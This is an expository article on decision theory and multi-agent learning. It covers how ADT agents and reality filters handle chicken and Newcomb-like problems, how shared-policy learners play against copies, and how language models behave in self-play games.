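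Plommer's game-show contestant makes a similar mistake when the host foresees which box she will actually open. She, though, can check the other box after every turn and see that it held $1,000. Her estimates of what each box would have paid are correct on average, but she never collects the money because she opens the plain box only on turns when the money is in the shiny one.

The commenter who had questioned the rebuttal pointed out that the evil problem doesn't refute the original theorem. The paper considers what the agent does as a certain setting shrinks to zero, and this limit may be impossible to compute. Omega would then have no program to run to make its prediction. The author accepted this, but the commenter also accepted that the proof contains an error, which the matching game is enough to show. So the two counterexamples apply to slightly different versions of the theory.

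Even a correct version of the theorem would have excluded most games. It assumed that every policy settles into a single pattern of behaviour and every embedder settles on a single payoff. The simple task of predicting a sequence of bits, for example, fails these conditions.

### When is a decision problem fair?

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because Omega can always punish the agents that use it. A theorem about good performance therefore needs a definition of which problems are fair. In the original paper, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it reasons. The evil problem meets this definition, since everyone who takes the plain box on a given turn gets the same amount. But it still puts one decision theory at a disadvantage, because Omega bases its prediction on that theory.

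The author of the counterexamples proposed a different test. An embedder E is "regret-free" if, for every other embedder F:

long-run payoff in E of the argmax agent for E ≥ long-run payoff in E of the argmax agent for F

In other words, an agent in E never has reason to wish it had believed it was in F. If an embedder passes this test, argmax does at least as well in that embedder as any policy on the list, because F could be a world that rewards exactly that policy.

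The evil problem isn't regret-free. An agent that wrongly believed its world always rewards taking the plain box would take that box every time and average $505, while the agent with the correct model averages $5.05.

However, a small change makes the problem regret-free. If Omega bases its prediction on whoever is actually choosing, nobody can get the $1,000, and every agent gets either $10 or nothing. The best policy is to take the shiny box, and a false belief can't improve on that. The change makes the prediction follow the chooser instead of staying fixed, much as the copy embedder does for the opponent's action in chicken.

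The author didn't think this definition was good enough for general use. It protects argmax from problems designed to punish it, but doesn't protect other decision theories from problems designed to punish them. One could instead define fairness separately for each kind of agent, but then one could excuse a simple agent's failure at an ordinary game by calling the game unfair to that agent.

The definition led to the conjecture that an ADT agent whose embedders are all regret-free does at least as well in the long run as argmax would with any embedder that keeps passing the filter. A promising attempt at a proof used a trader in the logical inductor's market. If a single embedder kept predicting a clearly higher payoff than the true one, the trader could make unlimited profits from the mismatch, so this couldn't continue. But the argument fails when several embedders tie for the highest prediction,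 as the copy and delusion embedders do in chicken.

### Repairing the filter

A month later, the same author returned to the problem in *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018). The initials in the title stand for evidential and causal decision theory. The post treats chicken as a counterexample to the conjecture and traces the failure to a difference between two quantities that an embedder can provide:

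- the payoff it predicts for the policy it recommends, and
- the payoff it predicts for the ADT driver itself, given that the driver is following that recommendation.

For the copy embedder, both quantities are 0.81. For the delusion embedder, the first is 0.81 but the second is 0, because the driver's copy follows the same recommendation. The second is a better guide to what the driver will get.

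The second quantity is unreliable for an embedder that the driver almost never uses, so the driver shouldn't simply rely on it. A trader with enough money in the logical inductor's market could bet that using a certain embedder would be disastrous. The driver would then avoid that embedder, the conditional bets would be called off, and the trader could repeat the trick forever at no cost. This is how an agent can keep believing that taking 10 would turn out badly.

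The repaired filter avoids this by multiplying the difference between the two quantities by the probability that the driver uses the embedder:

P(driver uses E) × |payoff E predicts for its recommendation − payoff E predicts for the driver, given that it uses E|

If the result is above the tolerance, the driver drops the embedder. When the driver almost never uses an embedder, the result is close to zero, so a false rumour can't rule that embedder out. In the chicken example, the result is 0.9 × |0.81 − 0.81| = 0 for the copy embedder and 0.1 × |0.81 − 0| = 0.081 for the delusion embedder. Once the tolerance falls below 0.081, the driver can't keep using the delusion embedder 10% of the time.

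The driver may still use the delusion embedder occasionally. If the driver never used it, the embedder would score zero and pass, and its prediction of 0.9 would lead the driver to use it again. With a tolerance of 0.001, the driver can use it in only about 0.1% of games, so the average payoff is about 0.809. As the tolerance shrinks, the average approaches 0.81.

The post also strengthens the original reality filter, which checked only that an embedder was right about the driver's payoff on average. The new version checks an embedder's predictions separately for each embedder the driver might be using. This change alone wouldn't have solved the chicken problem, because the delusion embedder correctly predicts a payoff of 0.81 when both drivers use the copy embedder and 0 when both use the delusion embedder.

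With both filters, the author proves that an ADT agent has "sublinear regret" compared with argmax on the true embedder. The agent's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of turns, so its average shortfall tends to zero. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's estimates of its own payoff are correct on average in the long run.
- So are its estimates of what argmax would earn with the true embedder.
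- The true embedder keeps passing the reality filter.
- The true embedder also keeps passing the new filter.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the agent keeps getting clearly less than the true embedder predicts for the action that embedder recommends. Because the agent is optimistic, it only uses embedders that predict at least as high a payoff as the true one. Any embedder it uses often must pass both filters, or a trader could profit by betting that the agent won't use it. The new filter ensures that the predicted payoff is close to the embedder's estimate of what the agent gets when it follows the recommendation, and the reality filter ensures that this estimate is close to what the agent really gets. The agent's real payoff is therefore at least about as high as the true embedder predicts, which contradicts the assumption.

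The term "true embedder" is odd in chicken, because the copy and delusion embedders are equally accurate about the games the drivers actually play, but only the copy embedder meets the fourth condition. The author notes that in the known examples where an accurate embedder fails the new filter, another equally accurate one seems to pass, and in that one the agent's choice influences its opponent's. This observation comes from a few small games and has not been proved in general.

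The theorem also needs a finite list of embedders, and the author found several obstacles to letting the list grow. The largest is that the tolerance has to shrink for the filters to remove bad models, but if it shrinks too quickly, even the true embedder fails while the logical inductor is still learning. Nobody had shown how slowly it must shrink, and the author thought the safe rate might be too slow to compute. A longer list makes this worse because many small errors can add up to a large one, so the tolerance has to shrink faster.

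### Is argmax on the true embedder good enough?

A commenter on the follow-up doubted that the theorem compares ADT with the right thing. Doing almost as well as argmax on the true embedder is useful only if argmax on that embedder is the best an agent can do. The commenter argued that in Newcomb's problem, an agent using argmax on the true embedder takes both boxes if the predictor can't foresee its random experiments. An agent with no regret by this standard would then miss the $1 million too.

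We can check this with the predictor that pays $1 million times the probability it assigns to option 1. Suppose an ADT agent has two embedders. In one, the prediction follows the agent's policy, so option 1 is better. In the other, the prediction is fixed, so option 2 is better because of the extra $1,000. The agent chooses option 1 with probability a, and the predictor knows a but not what the agent will do on a particular turn.

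With only the original reality filter, the agent switches between the embedders as it does in chicken. The first predicts $1,000,000 and the second predicts $1,000 + $1,000,000a, so they tie when a is 0.999. The agent then averages $999,001, so having the second embedder on its list costs it almost nothing.

With the repaired filter, the second embedder always passes, because an agent that chooses option 2 gets the predicted $1,000 + $1,000,000a. The first embedder predicts $1,000,000 for option 1, but an agent that chooses option 1 gets only $1,000,000a. The prediction matches that amount only if a is 1, and then the second embedder predicts $1,001,000 for option 2, so the agent switches to it. As the tolerance shrinks, the agent comes to choose option 2 almost every time and gets about $1,000. The repair gains 0.081 in chicken but loses nearly all of the $1 million here, in the kind of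 problem that ADT was supposed to solve.

The two games have different outcomes because a copy switches embedders at the same moment as the driver, while the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to switch. If the copies in chicken switched independently, the new filter would disfavor the copy embedder. A driver that swerved 90% of the time would sometimes meet a copy using the delusion embedder, so it would average less than the 0.81 that the copy embedder predicts. The delusion embedder's predictions would be correct, and the drivers would end up close to the Nash probability of 0.2, as we would expect from Demski's argument about agents that know their own policy.

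The commenter also knew of no example in which the repaired ADT does better than a simpler agent, which uses its logical inductor to estimate the expected payoff given each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. We can treat those estimates as an embedder that always passes both filters. Suppose another embedder also passes, and the agent takes the action it recommends often enough for the filters to matter. The two embedders must then agree on that action's expected payoff, so the other embedder can't predict a higher payoff than the simple agent already expects. Demski had guessed in 2017 that a better reality filter might turn ADT into something like this simpler agent.

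## Do learning agents find the best way to play against their copies?

An ADT driver starts with a list of models of its environment, but most artificial agents learn by trial and error. They play many times and come to favour the actions that gave high payoffs. Whether two copies that learn this way reach 0.1, the best common probability of going straight, depends on which payoffs they credit to an action.

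Suppose both drivers run the same learned policy with independent coins, and the policy currently goes straight with probability p. A driver can credit its action with its own payoff or with the pair's total payoff. These are the averages it will see:

| Current p | Own payoff: straight | Own payoff: swerve | Total payoff: straight | Total payoff: swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
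| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If the driver counts only its own payoff, going straight looks better when p is below 0.2 and swerving looks better when p is above it. Learning therefore stops at 0.2, the Nash probability, where each driver averages 0.80. If the driver counts both drivers' total payoff, the two actions tie at p = 0.1, so learning stops there and each driver averages 0.81.

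Running the same policy in both cars doesn't make the drivers count each other's payoffs. Engineers often use parameter sharing, which means training one network for many agents on their pooled experience. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) analyzes this method when each agent has its own reward. On average, each update moves the policy in a direction that would improve one randomly chosen agent's reward if all the others kept the current policy. In the running example, these updates lead to 0.2.

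The difference is only 0.01 here, but it can be much larger. In Aumann's version of chicken, copies that learn from their own payoffs go straight a third of the time and average 4⅔, while copies that learn from the total payoff always swerve and get 6. In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, copies that learn from their own payoffs defect and get 1 each, while those that learn from the total cooperate and get 3 each.

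Drivers can also learn the best probability, 0.1, from their own payoffs if they evaluate whole policies instead of individual actions. Both could use one probability for a while, then another, and keep the one with the highest average payoff. This is slow because the average payoffs differ only slightly. A driver would need about 400 games at 0.1 before its expected gain over always swerving was twice the standard error.

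### Copies on the same team

If both drivers want only to raise their total payoff, they are playing a common-payoff game, in which every player gets the same payoff. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Scott Emmons and colleagues start from a point they credit to the economists Marschak and Radner, that the best combination of strategies in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium. If one player could do better by changing strategy, the whole team would do better, so the original combination wouldn't have been the best.

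In chicken, this argument applies to the combination in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, which gives a total of 1.8. It doesn't apply directly to 0.1, which is the best probability only if both drivers use the same probability. But Emmons and colleagues prove that a best common strategy is also an equilibrium. This is true even if the strategy is only a local optimum, meaning that no small change made by all the copies together would improve it.

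To see why, suppose one player could raise the team's payoff by switching to some action. If every copy shifts a small probability ε to that action, the chance that exactly one copy switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from multiple ones, so the common strategy wasn't a local optimum.

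For example, if both drivers always swerve, one could increase the total by 0.2 by going straight instead. If both went straight with probability ε, the total would rise by 0.4ε − 2ε², which is positive for any ε between 0 and 0.2. When both go straight with probability 0.1, the total is 1.62, and neither driver can change it by acting alone. So 0.1 is ratifiable for drivers that care about the total, but not for selfish ones.

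The theorem also holds approximately for players whose interests nearly coincide. If each player's payoff is always within ε of a common payoff, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the team's best common strategy. In the running example, a selfish driver's payoff is always within 0.1 of the pair's average, so it can gain at most 0.2 by deviating from the best common strategy of 0.1, and the actual gain is 0.09.

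In a chicken-like example from the same paper, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each robot is equally likely to have high or low need, and neither knows the other's need. Each robot's payoff is the team's total.

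The best policy for both robots to share is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high. The paper reports a value of 4.28 for this policy, but the stated payoffs give about 5.04, and always being cautious already gives 5. If only the first robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the team averages 5.25. A robot's need works as a partial label because it sometimes gives the robots a reason to act differently.

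### When the copies are allowed to differ

Neither driver can improve on 0.1 by changing alone, but the two can improve on it by changing in opposite directions. If one goes straight with probability 0.1 + d and the other with probability 0.1 − d, their total is 1.62 + 2d². If both change by d in the same direction, it is 1.62 − 2d². So 0.1 is best for drivers that must stay alike, but changing in opposite directions raises the total, which reaches 1.8 when one always goes straight and the other always swerves.

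Emmons and colleagues prove that this is true of mixed strategies in general. When the copies are allowed to differ, a best common strategy remains a local optimum if and only if it involves no randomizing, except in some special cases where the players' choices barely interact. This matters when a designer trains one shared policy and then lets each agent keep learning separately. Retraining only one driver from 0.1 achieves nothing, but if both learn from slightly different starting points, the difference grows until one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves.

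They used GAMUT, a program that generates test games, to see how common such cases are. In its random games, every payoff is a random number between −100 and 100. In its coordination games, payoffs are positive when all players choose the same action and negative otherwise. They generated 100 games of each type for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions.

They then looked for the best common strategy in each game with 20 searches from random starting points. Half used a standard optimisation program. The other half used the replicator dynamic, a model of how successful behaviour spreads through a population, in which each action's probability changes at the rate:

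current probability × (action's expected payoff − average payoff)

In the running example with shared payoffs, this leads to 0.1 from any starting point except 0 and 1. A population in which nobody goes straight stays that way, because the rule multiplies current probabilities and so can't raise a probability of zero.

The best common strategy was mixed in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on the number of players and actions. It was never mixed in the coordination games, which are designed to reward players for doing the same thing. A single search found the best known strategy up to 93% of the time in small random games, but as little as 24% in harder ones. Running ten searches and keeping the best result raised this to at least 87%. These percentages come from games with randomly generated payoffs, so they don't measure how often real teams would gain if their members used different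 strategies.

Mixed strategies were also fragile. The team took the random games with mixed solutions and changed the payoffs slightly, in the way that would do the most harm, so that the players' interests no longer matched exactly. When every player then switched to a best reply at the same time, the original common payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game. Drivers at 0.1 risk the same failure. Both actions yield 1.62, so a tiny change in payoffs could lead both drivers to go straight, and their total would fall to zero.

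### Rewards that depend on the policy

When a learner plays a copy, its reward depends on its policy as well as on the action it takes. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of problem more generally. In one example, a self-driving car tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they behave the same way on both, and careful driving looks better. But once thousands of these cars are on the road and always drive carefully, people learn to cut in front of them. The experiment didn't show this because it measured the effect of an action while the policy stayed the same.

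They focus on value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually stops taking actions that look worse. Otherwise, its estimates would show a higher reward for another action under its current policy, and it would move away from that policy.

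A policy is ratifiable against a copy exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both copies to use it, so a value-based driver in the running example can settle only on 0.2. In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns 10 times the probability that the learner's policy assigns to taking one box, and taking both always earns 5 more. So the learner can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5, although always taking one would earn 10.

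They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, by much the same argument as Halpern's. But a learner may not be able to reach it. A common design, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except in a small and shrinking share of cases where it picks at random. It can't settle on 0.2, because its policy is always close to "always straight" or "always swerve".

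Two drivers that share one set of estimates and learn this way would alternate between mostly swerving and mostly going straight. While both mostly swerve, a driver that occasionally tries going straight earns nearly 1. The estimate for going straight rises above 0.8, so both drivers start going straight and crash until the estimate falls again. If the estimates are running averages, going straight eventually averages about 0.8, the same as swerving, so the drivers earn about 0.8 overall even though their policy never settles.

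Softmax learners, which increasingly favour better actions over time, can settle on a mixture of actions. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus. The best policy is to flee to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. The learners reliably found it as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. The tests covered many settings, with at least 20,000 runs at each.

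In another test, a learner plays rock–paper–scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities, like a copy that randomizes independently. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The softmax learners didn't seem to settle on a policy, and the ε-greedy learners moved from one action to another in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind can converge, but have no proof. Converging wouldn't have helped much, because the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly, which averages −3, while copies that always play rock draw every game and get 0.

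Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities directly, to future work. They also note that learners that assign values to whole policies usually learn to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in the running example is 0.1.

### Planning over whole policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it picks the policy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case among them.

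They tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor reads the agent's policy and is between 50% and 100% accurate. Taking only the closed box is better when the accuracy is above 55%, and taking both is better below that. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the right policy for the predictor's accuracy. They report that it also behaved optimally in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, including in cases that call for a mixed strategy, but give no figures for these games.

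The agent had nothing to learn in the Newcomb test, because its designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its success shows that picking the policy with the highest score gives the right answer when the agent's model is right. An ordinary agent that scored the same policies with the same model would have made the same choice.

In the test of learning, the payoffs didn't depend on the agent's policy. The agent chose between two slot machines, one that paid out 30% of the time and one that paid out 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the 70% machine could also lose the agent 1,000.

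| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median shortfall from the best policy | Rate of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian agent that had the right prior, it did no better in a dangerous world and worse in a mostly safe one. Its caution would matter in chicken if the drivers didn't know whether they shared a coin. A driver that plans for the worst case would assume that they did and always swerve, giving up the extra 0.01 it might have earned with independent coins.

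### One network, two roles

In some games, even the right credit and unlimited training can't help agents that share a network. Researchers in multi-agent learning often illustrate this with the XOR game, in which two agents each choose one of two actions and both get 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. Their interests are identical, so neither has any reason to exploit the other. The problem is that a shared policy may be unable to produce the behaviour they need:

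- A deterministic policy makes both agents choose the same action, so they get 0.
- A policy that picks the first action with probability p succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5.
- A policy that sees an agent label can tell the first agent to choose one action and the second to choose the other, so they get 1.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a shared policy without labels can't learn the best solution to this game, but agents with separate policies can learn it by following the gradient of their reward. The paper also uses the game as a counterexample to value decomposition, a popular family of methods that compute the team's score from a separate score for each agent. *HyperMARL* (2024) proves a similar result for a game in which two agents get 1 each if they differ and still get 0.5 each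 if they match. A shared random policy can get at most 0.75 per agent on average in that game.

The ranking method of Patil and colleagues, in which agents broadcast random numbers, solved the XOR game without fixed labels. It also solved a version in which three agents must choose three different actions. But it failed when it was trained with two agents on the three-action game and a third was then added. The random numbers still ordered the agents, but the network hadn't learned what a third agent should do.

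Some systems let agents choose in turn, with each seeing the earlier choices. This can solve the XOR game, but Patil and colleagues point out that someone has to decide who goes first, and identical agents face the same problem in making that decision.

The simplest remedy is to add a label to each agent's input. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can then represent a different policy for every agent. Those policies can still be hard to learn. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), agents had to travel to a landmark of their own colour. A shared network couldn't do this without labels, because the agents couldn't tell what colour they were. Adding labels made the task possible, but performance dropped sharply with as few as three colours. A larger network didn't solve the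 problem, which suggested that learning one agent's role was interfering with learning another's.

Agents can also combine labels with a shared coin. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) gives two agents the same random bit but different rules for using it. If the bit is 0, the first agent takes one action and the second takes the other. If the bit is 1, they swap. Because their rules differ, the agents never choose the same action, and the random bit means each agent takes each action half the time.

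### Language models that play themselves

Instances of a language model share a policy. The network turns a prompt into probabilities for the next word, and a random number generator picks the word. Two instances with the same prompt are therefore copies that randomize independently, unless their generators have the same seed, in which case they pick the same words.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ordinary chicken and a version with a worse crash. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other and themselves, with five trials per pairing. The other nine, which were more advanced, played only against fixed strategies. All the models ran at a setting that makes their answers random, and in most games they played ten rounds and could see the earlier rounds.

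The design separates self-play from other matches, but the main result for risk combines all opponents. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a risk-taking index based on how often a model takes the risky option in chicken, so most models usually swerve. The index doesn't show how well they play against themselves, because that also depends on how often two copies go straight in the same round. In the running example, copies that each go straight 9% of the time would average about 0.81 if they chose independently, but only about 0.73 if they always made the same choice.

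Some evidence suggests that the models can randomize. Affonso reports that they came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies, which is to choose each side half the time. But they could also produce an even split by alternating between heads and tails, which an opponent could learn to predict. Two copies that alternated from the same starting choice would always match, so in chicken they would swerve together in one round and crash in the next.
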